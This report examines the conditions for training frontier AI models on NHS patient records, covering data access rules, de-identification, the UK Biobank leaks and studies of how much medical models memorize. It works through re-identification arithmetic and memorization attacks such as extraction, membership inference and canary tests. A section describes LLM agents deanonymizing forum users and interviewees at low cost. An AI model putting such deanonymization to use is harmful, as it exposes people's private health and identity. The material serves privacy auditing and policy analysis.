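# Training frontier AI models on public health records: the conditions for doing it safely

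## What public health records hold and how researchers reach them today

Public health records are the files that a public health system keeps on its patients, in many cases from birth to death. They contain diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, operations, letters and scans. Medical researchers have long drawn statistics from them. Governments, universities and companies now also want to use them to train artificial intelligence, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which developers train at very large scale and usually offer to the public. This report covers the conditions under which a government could safely allow a frontier model to be trained on its patients' records.

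England has the most material on this question. Its National Health Service (NHS) covers almost the whole population, and since the covid-19 pandemic it has run a national research platform with published rules. Those rules developed around statistical research. How well they would apply to training a frontier model depends on what the records contain and how researchers access them.

### From the consulting room to the national database

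When the pandemic began, no researcher could study the linked records of everyone in England. In March 2020 the health secretary issued a notice directing general practices to provide the information needed for the covid-19 response. According to *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*, this effort produced a national dataset from general practitioners and a secure platform for analysing it. *Linked electronic health records for research on a nationwide cohort* (Wood, Denholm and colleagues, 2021) described the first version, which covered 54.4 million people, more than 96% of the population.

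Most of the collection consists of codes with dates. GPs record diagnoses, symptoms, test results and referrals using terms from SNOMED CT, a clinical dictionary. The national GP dataset uses around 34,000 of these terms and holds some 4.9 billion records. Hospital data go back to 1997 and give diagnoses, procedures and dates of admission and discharge. Pharmacy data give the name, strength and quantity of the drugs that community pharmacies have dispensed since April 2018, in about 2.3 billion entries. Death registrations give the date, place and cause of death. Researchers could also access data on talking therapies and maternity care by July 2025, according to a coverage table from the BHF Data Science Centre (2025), a unit funded by the British Heart Foundation.

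One person's entries, sorted by date, form a sequence, such as a high blood pressure reading, a prescription a month later, a change of dose, a hospital admission for a stroke, and a death. Sequences like this suit both statistical analysis and training AI models.

The codes hold less detail than what the clinician wrote. *Incidence and prevalence of Takayasu arteritis in England* (Lax, Mizani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a patient ends up with a non-specific code when a doctor records only "vasculitis", an inflammation of the blood vessels, even if everybody on the ward knew which rare form it was. Free-text notes and letters hold the clinician's reasoning and doubts, and often the patient's family circumstances, but they mostly stay in the systems of the hospital or practice that produced them. Scans are also scattered. In *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge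 treatments* (2026), the UK's new Health Data Research Service describes a project led by University College London that will link 750,000 NHS heart scans to the patients' wider records. The service also acknowledges there that different parts of the health system still hold most health data separately.

Researchers value whole-population coverage because a single source misses cases and small samples contain too few people with rare outcomes. Wood and colleagues give figures for both problems. Of the 98,721 people who had a first stroke or mini-stroke between January and October 2020, 30% appeared only in GP records and another 4% only in the death registry, so a study of hospital data alone would have missed about a third of them. Among almost 20 million people under thirty, the linked records showed 79 covid-19 deaths by the end of October 2020, too few to capture reliably without a dataset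 of national size.

### One study, from application to published table

A study of Takayasu arteritis, a rare inflammation of the aorta and its main branches, shows how the system works for ordinary research. The previous British estimate of how many people live with the disease, published in 2009, was based on 14 patients. Lax and colleagues wanted to count the patients in all of England.

The researchers needed several permissions. A research ethics committee had approved the programme of the consortium they belonged to. The consortium had also applied to the NHS body that then held the data. NHS England, which runs the health service, has since taken over that role. According to its *Transparency Notice*, its staff vet the applicants and their purpose and check that the request is lawful. Both sides then sign a data sharing agreement that specifies which data the researchers may see. After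 the consortium's application, its board approved the individual project. Because the consortium's subject was covid-19, the study also asked whether the pandemic had led to missed or late diagnoses.

The team then worked in a secure data environment (many British sources call it a trusted research environment), a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. NHS England links a patient's entries by NHS number, then removes the name, address, NHS number and exact date of birth. It substitutes an artificial key and replaces the postcode with a small geographical area. Each data sharing agreement gets its own set of keys, according to the Health Data Gateway's *NHS England Secure Data Environment*, so two research teams cannot use the keys to match their extracts. The resulting records are called de-identified data because they contain no direct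 identifiers, though somebody may still be able to trace them to a person.

Inside the environment, one researcher identified everyone whose hospital record had the code for Takayasu arteritis, and another ran the statistics. Codes can be wrong, so the team had already checked 62 coded cases against records at five hospital trusts. Twelve turned out to be something else, including a heart condition with a similar name.

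The last step was output checking. NHS England requires researchers to submit every output for review before they download or share it. Under its rules, the team rounded counts to the nearest five and suppressed any below ten. The released tables show 1,285 people living with the disease in mid-2022, or 22.5 per million, and about 70 new cases a year, with breakdowns by sex, age, ethnicity and region. The smallest group in the table of new cases, people of mixed ethnicity, has a count of ten over seventeen years.

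The study took seven years from the award of the grant, which the team blames on barriers to accessing national data. The government's remedy is the Health Data Research Service, which the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) describes as a government-owned company that will offer a single point of access to linked GP, hospital, prescribing, genomic and imaging data. NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* promises access in weeks, whereas researchers now spend months on approvals and months more on linkage. Researchers on the service's new projects will still analyse the data in secure environments.

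### The Five Safes

These steps follow the Five Safes, a framework from official statistics that judges data access by five questions. In 2003 the UK Office for National Statistics was considering a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records, and the proposal to its board divided the protection of confidentiality into safe projects, people, settings and outputs. Ritchie and Green write in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* that "safe data" was added by 2008 so that the framework could also describe data released openly, and that the present name dates from around 2012. The questions below paraphrase Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'*.

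| Dimension | Question | In the Takayasu study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | An ethics committee, the NHS data holder and a consortium board gave approval |
| Safe people | Will these researchers use the data properly? | Only accredited researchers had access |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | The records stayed on NHS England's platform |
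| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal who someone is? | Artificial keys replaced direct identifiers |
| Safe outputs | Could the statistical results reveal anything about a person? | NHS England's rules hid small counts, and a checker reviewed the results |

Ritchie stresses that each dimension is a scale. A data holder can relax one control if the others make up for it, as long as the arrangement as a whole is safe. Ritchie and Green compare the extremes. A statistics office that puts a file on the internet controls neither the users nor their purposes, so the data must be fully anonymous. A secure research centre strictly controls projects, people, settings and outputs, and does little to the data beyond removing identifiers. Ritchie and Green define de-identified data as records that would reasonably allow somebody to identify the people in them if their use were unregulated.

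The confidentiality of a record in NHS England's environment therefore depends mostly on the controls around it. Once information leaves, the vetting of researchers and the locked-down computer system no longer protect it, and anything the output check let through cannot be recalled. That check therefore matters far more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

The framework's proponents acknowledge that it does not set how much risk is acceptable. Ritchie and Green note that a careless data holder can answer all five questions and still run a bad system. The wording of the questions also varies. Ritchie asks whether a use is appropriate, but the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Building confidence in the handling and use of data* also asks whether it is ethical and clearly for the benefit of the public. The stricter wording matters when the applicant is a company with a product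 to sell.

### How a model learns from records

A frontier AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to make a prediction. The weights start out random. During training, software gives the model a stretch of data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After billions of adjustments, the weights capture patterns in the data, but people generally cannot tell what an individual weight contributes by inspecting it. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and probe the model without having seen the data.

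The method that trains language models to predict the next word also works on dated medical codes. A model trained this way, called a health-record model, learns mainly from sequences of patient events and predicts the next event. The largest published example comes from the United States. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Comet on de-identified records pooled by health systems that use Epic's software. The data covered 118 million patients and 115 billion events, which the team converted into 151 billion tokens, the small units that the models process. The largest model has a billion weights and was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or about eleven passes over the same histories.

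Comet takes a patient's medical history and generates possible futures event by event. It estimates the risk of a heart attack, for example, as the share of those futures that contain one. On 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models built for one task each, but it did worse on outcomes for patients with high cholesterol. The developers started from random weights, so Comet learned everything it can do from patient records. It can predict only events in its medical vocabulary, and it needs a coded history to produce useful results.

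A frontier model differs on each of these points. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Health records could enter at either stage, as codes or free-text notes, and would alter the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. The model replies in ordinary language to anyone with an account. It has also learned public facts about named people from news stories and social media, which could help someone connect a de-identified history to a person. A health-record model inside a hospital network has few users and little to connect its records to, so evidence that one kind of model is safe is only limited evidence that the other is.

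### What the old safeguards take for granted

Training a model inside a secure data environment is not unusual. NHS England's *Secure Data Environment* advertises machine learning among its tools, and HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, lists work there to apply a model called Foresight to 57 million de-identified records. The framework is harder to apply when someone wants to take the trained model out of the environment.

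Ritchie's question about outputs concerns "statistical results". *The Five Safes as a privacy context* (2025) likewise treats the framework as a way to control the risk of disclosure when statistical offices publish. Health research inherited the expectation that outputs would be statistics. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023) write in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* that these environments have traditionally released aggregate results such as summary tables, graphs and statistical models. Such results are small enough for a person to read and check, and they describe groups. For example, a checker could go through the Takayasu tables in an afternoon, and every count in them represents about ten people or more.

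The Five Safes could in principle extend further, since Ritchie and Green allow for projects that produce data for others to use. But the usual ways of checking outputs were developed for tables. Lax and colleagues used exact counts for their more elaborate calculations because they judged the method too complex for anyone to work back to the number of patients. That is sensible for a few dozen ratios, but Kerasidou and colleagues warn that in certain cases an outsider can reconstruct a trained model's training data or find out who was in it. In those cases, the model's complexity hinders the checker more than it protects the patient.

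The working meanings of de-identification, safe output, secure setting, consent, legitimacy and public benefit come from research that produced small, readable results about groups. Each concept needs to be tested against a model with billions of weights that no checker can read. Memorization, a model's retention of details from particular training records, also needs testing, and nobody had to consider it when the product was a table.

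## What de-identification and vetted access protect against

A developer training a model on NHS England's records would start with two existing protections, the removal of direct identifiers and the vetting of users. Their value depends on how easily somebody could recognise a patient without a name and how reliably the approval process keeps out people who shouldn't have access.

### One patient in three kinds of data

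Helen Marsh is an invented patient, born on 14 March 1958 and living in Shrewsbury. She went into hospital for a hip replacement on 6 May 2019 and had a stroke on 2 November 2021.

| Kind of data | What a researcher would see | Who could get back to Helen |
|---|---|---|
| De-identified | Woman, born 1958, Shropshire; hip replacement 6 May 2019; stroke 2 November 2021 | Anyone who knows enough about her to recognise the entries |
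| Pseudonymised | The same entries under the key 7Q2F, with the list of keys and names stored elsewhere | Whoever holds the list, and anyone who recognises the entries |
| Anonymous | The number of women in their sixties in the West Midlands who had a stroke in 2021 | Nobody |

Pseudonymised data, such as the records on NHS England's platform, are one kind of de-identified data. The key lets the data holder add next year's entries to the right history, but it does not hide what happened to Helen or when. A colleague who remembers the day of her hip operation could pick out her row and learn about the stroke and everything else in it. The regional count protects her from this, but it leaves out the individual histories that a health-record model learns from. A data holder could in principle blur those histories until they were anonymous too, though this would remove much of the detail that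 makes them useful.

### Two legal tests

The Privacy Rule, issued under the 1996 US statute HIPAA, gives a hospital two ways to de-identify medical records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, all dates more exact than a year, and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, a person with statistical expertise certifies that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". The Privacy Rule no longer applies to records de-identified by either method, so the hospital can share or sell them without asking the patients.

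British and European law instead treats information as personal if its holder or anyone else could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. Rocher and Morley explain in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the UK's data protection regulator counts data as personal if someone could re-identify people in it with public resources and standard investigative techniques. Pseudonymised records remain personal data for whoever holds the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that they may not be personal data for a recipient who has neither the key nor a realistic way to identify anyone.

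Helen's row would fail Safe Harbor because it has exact dates and a county. It would pass if the hospital cut the dates to years and replaced the county with an area the size of a state, but a British regulator would still ask who might recognise her. Safe Harbor's checklist is easier to apply and gives a hospital certainty, but it deals with identifiers one at a time, and people are usually recognisable by a combination of ordinary facts.

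### How few facts single somebody out

Combining a few facts can narrow a search to about one person. England has about 57 million people. Dividing them by 90 years of birth, two sexes and 300 local districts gives 54,000 groups of about 1,050 people each. A neighbour who knows those three things about Helen still has about a thousand candidates. If the neighbour also knows one dated event that one person in 1,000 shares, such as a hospital admission on a particular day, about one candidate remains.

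Helen's own row certainly matches, and on average about one other woman in her group will match by coincidence. The chance that no one else matches is about 35%. Matching on a second, equally rare event reduces the expected number of other matches to roughly 0.001, so her row is almost certainly the only one. The national GP dataset alone averages more than eighty entries a person, which gives an acquaintance plenty of events to choose from.

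The sum assumes that people are spread evenly across the groups, and that events happen regardless of age, sex, place or each other. None of this is quite true. Hip replacements are mostly for older people, so more patients match Helen than the sum implies, and far fewer match a man of 25 who has had one. Birmingham has over a million residents, but the Isles of Scilly have about 2,000, which leaves around eleven people in a group before the neighbour knows any medical facts. Related events add little information, since somebody who knows about a heart attack learns almost nothing from the stent fitted the next day. The neighbour may also misremember the date, or the hospital may have coded it wrongly, and either mistake makes the search harder. The estimate is a rough guide for a typical patient, and people with rare conditions or in small places are easier to find than it suggests.

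The same reasoning applies to records that satisfy Safe Harbor. In a state of six million people, about 33,000 share a given year of birth and sex. Adding one event that 1 in 1,000 people had in a given year leaves about 33 candidates, and a second such event leaves well under one. Long histories can therefore single people out even after a hospital has removed every identifier that Safe Harbor lists. Rocher and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that fifteen demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Rocher and Morley cite that estimate to argue that individual records are often unique even when a dataset is incomplete.

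### The argument for safe access

Data holders often defend access by pointing out that the data are de-identified and the users are vetted. For the conclusion that access is safe to follow, five things have to be true:

1. The records contain no direct identifiers.
2. Without direct identifiers, nobody could work out whose record is whose by any reasonable effort.
3. The approved researchers will not try to.
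4. Only the approved researchers can reach the records.
5. The records stay where the approval and the contract have force.

The arithmetic above shows that someone could work out whose record is whose, at least if they know the patient. If only honest researchers ever see the records, it hardly matters that somebody else could recognise Helen. But the argument then depends entirely on the claims about people and place, and the best-documented test of those comes from UK Biobank.

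### UK Biobank's fourteen years of access

UK Biobank is a charity that recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They gave samples, answered questions about their lives and agreed to let researchers around the world use their data, including linked health records. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data. The charity vets each institution and researcher, approves each project and makes the institution sign a contract that forbids sharing the data. It had also adopted the Five Safes, but according to the oversight committee report it published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), "safe settings" meant a contract with strict security terms, and "safe outputs" meant that staff reviewed publications. From 2012 until mid-2024, approved researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded the data to their own systems.

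Some of those files ended up on the public internet. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and a few researchers uploaded participants' data along with it. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022, its chief executive told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026). In March 2026 the Guardian reported that the problem had recurred many times. Rocher and Morley put the number of legal takedown notices at 80 or more and describe one file with millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 people. Some data were still public months after UK Biobank first learned of the problem, according to *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), a post by the privacy campaign group medConfidential.

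The Guardian also tested whether a reporter could find a particular person in the data. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation were enough to locate her hospital diagnoses. This is to be expected, because half a million people born over some 34 years include roughly 600 women for each month of birth, and few of them will have had the same major operation at the same time.

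Collins replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the participant had provided the information herself, and that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly. Her cooperation made the test ethical, but a former husband or an old colleague might well know the two facts she gave. Collins also acknowledged that the possibility of identification can never be eliminated, and advised participants to be careful about what they reveal on social media. That precaution does not protect them from friends and relatives who already have the information.

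### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One described tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses.

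The UK Biobank committee traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. For the full dataset, the lead researcher reported that a postgraduate not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and advertised them. At another hospital, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The committee could not fully explain the third listing. Its screenshot matched a project at one hospital, but the dataset that this hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project. The committee warned that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and had little chance to verify it.

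In the two cases with an explanation, someone other than the approved person used the account. The rule that kept data on the platform was just as easy to get round. Since 2024 UK Biobank had required most researchers to work on its own cloud platform and had marked the files it supplied there as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take their results away. The sellers altered the supplied tables, so the platform treated them as the researcher's own work. Policy and training were the only safeguards against this, and nobody inspected the files before they were downloaded.

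The cases spanned more than one country. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told Parliament that Yale University's access had also been suspended over a data breach, according to a DW news report (Hallam, 2026).

### What the review found

The June report describes weaknesses well beyond the three listings. UK Biobank had allowed around 1,500 institutions to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted their copies after their contracts ended. About 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026. The committee's independent risk expert noted that UK Biobank's monitoring had not detected any of the listings, and that without the tip-off it might never have known about them.

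The committee made nine recommendations and the board accepted them all. UK Biobank will follow up and audit the deletion of old copies, stop participant-level files from leaving the platform (with automated checks planned for 2027), set up a dedicated security team and review how it approves researchers. Incidents must be reported to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours. The committee also wants joint research with other data holders into the risk of re-identification, where it found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour".

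The government had the platform suspended in April. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, promised researchers a phased return from September, at first without any downloads, but the return was delayed. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November, Collins wrote on 22 October that an outside security firm had cleared the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data.

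### Names absent, no sale known

UK Biobank responded to the listings mainly by saying that the data contained no names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers, and that it believed nobody had bought the data. Both points are somewhat reassuring. A stranger who opened the tables would not have seen whose records they were. To de-identify the data, the charity also withholds free text, rare occupations and the hospital a patient attended, blurs faces in brain scans, and gives less precise locations in thinly populated areas.

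But the tables did contain the kind of information that singles people out. Hallam reports that Murray's examples of what might have been taken included sex, month and year of birth, attendance dates, lifestyle habits, mental health and health outcomes. Murray added that the charity could not guarantee that nobody was identifiable. The committee's chair wrote in the covering letter that researchers receive no indirectly identifiable information, but the UK Biobank report itself accepts that a motivated person could, with difficulty, re-identify someone by combining the data with public sources.

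The absence of a known sale is less reassuring, because the exported data had already left the platform and copies can spread without a payment. At least one seller handed over a real extract of participants' records, although the recipient was a contractor working for UK Biobank. The charity also says that, to its knowledge, nobody in 14 years has identified a participant without that person's help. That is some reassurance, given how many researchers have held the data. But a person who quietly looked up an acquaintance would have no reason to report it, and the charity's monitoring had missed advertisements on a public website.

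Pseudonymisation helped UK Biobank trace the leak. Its analysts matched the leaked tables and screenshots to internal records to identify which projects had received them, and the charity then banned the institutions it held responsible. British law also makes it a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data without the data holder's consent, though a British prosecutor would struggle to act against a seller in another country.

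### Language models and the cost of looking

Until recently, the effort needed to identify people in the records protected most of them. An acquaintance may remember the date of Helen's operation, but a stranger would have to find her, read years of her posts and compare them with the records. Few people would spend days on that. Research from 2026 suggests that language models can do this kind of work cheaply.

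In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues gave an AI agent anonymised profiles of users of the technology forum Hacker News. The agent searched the web and identified many of them for one to four dollars a profile, a task that would have taken a human investigator hours. In separate tests, the team's system matched pseudonymous accounts across two sets. It found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li used widely available models with web search to study 24 interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. Li linked six of them to particular scientific publications, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

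Neither study used patient records. Forum posts and interviews contain opinions, projects and turns of phrase, whereas a coded history contains only dates and diagnoses. The results apply most directly to doctors' letters and free-text notes, which describe a patient's circumstances in sentences. For coded records, the models would mainly help collect outside information, because an agent can gather, at little cost, what a named person has said in public about illnesses and operations. Nobody has measured how often this information would be enough to find the person in a national dataset. The UK Biobank committee wants its re-identification research to take account of the latest AI models, and named Anthropic's Claude and Mythos.

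Cheaper searching can also change the legal status of records under the British and European test, which depends on cost and available technology. Unchanged records that a data holder reasonably judged anonymous in 2020 could count as personal data now. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital that has removed the 18 listed kinds of identifier meets the standard whatever tools the recipient has, unless the hospital actually knows that somebody could identify a patient from the remaining data.

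### What the safeguards achieve before training

Removing identifiers prevents accidental recognition. A researcher working through thousands of stroke patients does not learn their names, and someone who steals the file cannot search it for a famous patient by name. According to medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), de-identified means only that "you can't find someone you don't know". The group overstates the risk when it adds that knowing anything about someone is enough to find them, because a common fact will match many patients. But two or three dated events are often enough, and language models are making such facts easier to collect, even about strangers.

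Vetting reduces the number of people who could try to re-identify patients and gives each of them something to lose. It works only while the records stay where the data holder controls the user accounts and what data leaves. UK Biobank lacked that control for most of its history. NHS England's output checks give it considerably stronger control, though the records on its platform are still personal data in NHS England's hands.

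A developer who trains a model in such an environment can therefore rely on both protections during training. Once the model is available to the public, nobody vets its users. If it had retained parts of individual histories, the removal of names would be the only protection left, and that did not stop a newspaper from finding a woman by her month of birth and an operation.

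## How far models memorize individual patients

The risk to patients after a model's release depends largely on how much the model retained from their records. Since 2025, several teams have measured this in medical models, but these were all far smaller than the largest frontier models, so the results may not hold for a model trained on a whole country's records.

### Recalling a patient and predicting one

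A useful medical model makes correct predictions about people whose records it never processed. It does this by generalizing, which means learning a pattern from many patients and applying it to a new one. For example, it will predict diabetes for a patient who takes insulin, because almost everyone who takes insulin has diabetes. Memorization means retaining details of particular records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a 36-year-old. A model should suggest tuberculosis if this patient has weight loss and a cough. It should not suggest tuberculosis for a patient with only high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record was in the training data.

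A model may predict a patient's diagnosis because it memorized her record or because it learned from similar patients, and nobody can tell which by reading the output. Suppose a user enters Helen Marsh's hip replacement and prescriptions, and the model predicts a stroke. To find out why, a researcher could retrain the model without Helen's record and enter the same prompt. A weaker prediction would mean the original model had drawn on her record, while an equally strong one would mean the prediction came from the many other patients who resemble her. Retraining a large model for each patient is far too expensive, so most studies keep a group of patients out of the training data and measure whether the model does better on the patients it trained on than on the held-out group.

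Researchers test for memorization by trying the attacks an outsider might use. Extraction recovers part of a training record, such as the next ten entries in a patient's history. Membership inference determines only whether a patient's record was in the training data. An attacker may also want to learn a single sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis of depression.

The harm from membership inference depends on whose records went into the model. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well patients will respond to cancer immunotherapy. Anyone who shows that a person's record helped train it has learned that the person has cancer. If a model were trained on the records of nearly everyone in England, the same finding would reveal almost nothing. For national records, membership inference therefore matters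 mainly as a sensitive test of whether a model retains anything about individuals.

### What an attacker must already know

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests for health-record models and tried them on EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Most of the tests assume a user who can send prompts and read the answers but cannot see the model's weights. The team varied how much the user knew about a patient, from nothing, to basic facts such as age, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the patient's record.

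One test measured how closely the model's continuations matched the real histories of 3,000 patients. The matches improved as the prompt grew longer, but the best ones were short records full of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal values. Reproducing a normal blood count reveals little about a patient, because the model would probably produce the same result for anyone.

Another test therefore looked only at three groups of diagnoses that carry social stigma. The team removed every code directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis.

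| Diagnosis group | Patients flagged from age and similar facts | Flagged from 10 codes | Flagged from 50 codes | Share of flags that were correct, 50 codes | Share of affected patients flagged, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0 | 6 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 49 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 0 | 8 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Someone who knew only a patient's age learned nothing from the model, but someone who knew fifty codes from the patient's record could sometimes learn a great deal. Even then, the model missed about nine in ten of the affected patients. Few neighbours or colleagues would know that many codes, but an insurer or employer that had obtained part of the record might.

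These numbers don't measure how much of the disclosure was memorization, because a model that diagnoses well also predicts better with more information. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain type of white blood cell, which would make a doctor suspect HIV too. In a more troubling case, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who visited the emergency department and soon went home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no relevant clue in the prompt, though a doctor who sees repeated falls in middle age may well ask about drinking.

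To investigate such cases, the team changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If the diagnosis disappears after a small change, the model had probably tied it to one person. In the team's published example, a prediction of alcohol abuse held for people of similar age and weakened for older ones, which could simply reflect how common the diagnosis is at different ages. A membership test on 10,000 records found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others. The team also prompted the model with diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, led to sensitive predictions, but both were already the kind of condition the test was looking for.

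The study did not confirm any case in which the model recalled a hidden diagnosis from one patient's record. Its lasting contribution is its method of measuring risk against what the attacker already knows. The figures in the table need to be compared with results for similar patients outside the training data, and a team at Imperial College London has since made that comparison.

### A model trained on 228,508 patients

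Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and kept the records of 28,560 others out of training. The median record was short, at 337 tokens. The team sorted laboratory values into ten bands and replaced exact dates, which make a history easy to recognise, with tokens for the time between events.

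The researchers first tested whether the model could reproduce records. They chose 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with long histories, gave the model up to 400 tokens of each record, and had it generate the next 100. More context improved its accuracy for both groups, as it would for a model that had learned general patterns. At its best point in training, and with most of the context available, the model was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on the training patients than on the held-out patients, a difference of less than one token per patient.

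The second experiment concerned depression, which about 12% of the patients had in their records. The team selected 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis. It prompted the model with the shortest opening stretch of each patient's record that no other training patient shared, checked that this stretch did not contain the diagnosis, and generated 20 continuations. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. For patients who had never had the diagnosis, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model could therefore predict depression slightly, but no better for patients whose records it had trained on.

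This result is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out an excess of up to 1.6 percentage points among training patients. The attack was also weak by design because its prompts were short. In about a third of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appears after the thousandth token, which the continuations often could not reach. Someone with a longer piece of the record might do better, but the model's ordinary clinical predictions would also improve, making the comparison harder to interpret.

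### The canary test, step by step

Clinical events always leave some doubt, because a model can predict them from other events. A canary removes the doubt. It is a random marker that the researchers plant in the training data, and no medical knowledge helps a model to guess it. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model for this test, with the same design and data plus the markers:

1. Before training, the team gives every patient a marker, A or B, at random, so that half the patients have each.
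2. The marker goes at the very end of the patient's record.
3. The model trains on the marked records in the usual way.
4. The team then gives the model each record without its marker and reads off how likely the model considers A and B.
5. If *p* is the probability on the correct marker, the patient's score is 2*p* − 1. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means certainty about the correct marker, and −1 means certainty about the wrong one.
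6. The team repeats the procedure for the held-out patients, who also have random markers that the model never saw. The model can only guess for them, so any better result for the training patients must come from memorization.

The team summarised its results using the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that appears in most studies of this kind. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

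Early in training, the AUC was 0.512 for the training patients. It rose to 0.549 when the model made its best predictions on new patients, while the AUC for held-out patients stayed at 0.500. With more than 200,000 patients, this difference is far larger than chance would produce, so the model had retained some information about the patients it was trained on.

The model had retained very little about each training patient. On average, it gave the correct marker a probability of about 50.4%. It put more than 55% on the correct marker for 30,529 training patients and more than 55% on the wrong one for 22,311. It put more than 75% on the correct marker for one patient and more than 75% on the wrong marker for another, as would be expected from guessing. Nobody could have used these outputs to learn a particular patient's marker with any confidence.

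A finding of little memorization means little unless the test can detect heavy memorization, so the team trained the same kind of model on just 1,000 patients, for far longer than anyone would in practice. That model's AUC was 1.000 on its training patients and 0.500 on the others, and it gave the correct marker a probability above 75% for 979 of the 1,000. A companion paper, *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026), reports that this model could also reproduce the clinical events in its training records almost perfectly once it had enough context. The marker test and the more direct reconstruction test therefore agreed in this extreme case, but nobody has yet shown how closely they agree in models that people would actually use.

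The canary test also has weaknesses. It gives the model the patient's entire history, which few attackers would have, and it tests whether the model remembers a marker, not a diagnosis. The results also depend on how researchers plant the markers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of language models during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), found that a canary placed very late could look more memorized than one repeated many more times earlier. Adding other canaries also sharply increased measured memorization. Stibbe and colleagues marked every patient, so their result may overstate what the unmarked model retained. The marked and unmarked models performed almost equally well on five clinical prediction tasks, which is some evidence that the markers changed little else.

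### Models trained on clinical notes

Free-text notes, unlike coded records, have their own wording, which language models learn to reproduce. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models, each with about eight billion weights, to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They left the names and dates in to find out how much sensitive content the models would retain. They then gave the models the beginning of each note and checked their continuations for 30 consecutive tokens that matched the original.

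| Model | Tokens of the note supplied | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 50 | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 500 | 8.82% | 30.52% |

Even before fine-tuning, the models matched 7% to 9% of the notes when given 500 tokens. They had not trained on these patients, so the matches presumably came from standard phrases and repetition within the notes. The effect of training is the difference between the last two columns, roughly 21 percentage points for the longer prompts.

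The fine-tuned Llama model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers across its 10,000 answers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The team checked each one against the original note. The published examples suggest that some of the names belong to doctors rather than patients, and a model can get an age right by chance. Even so, the model received only part of each note, so hundreds of correct names are a serious leak.

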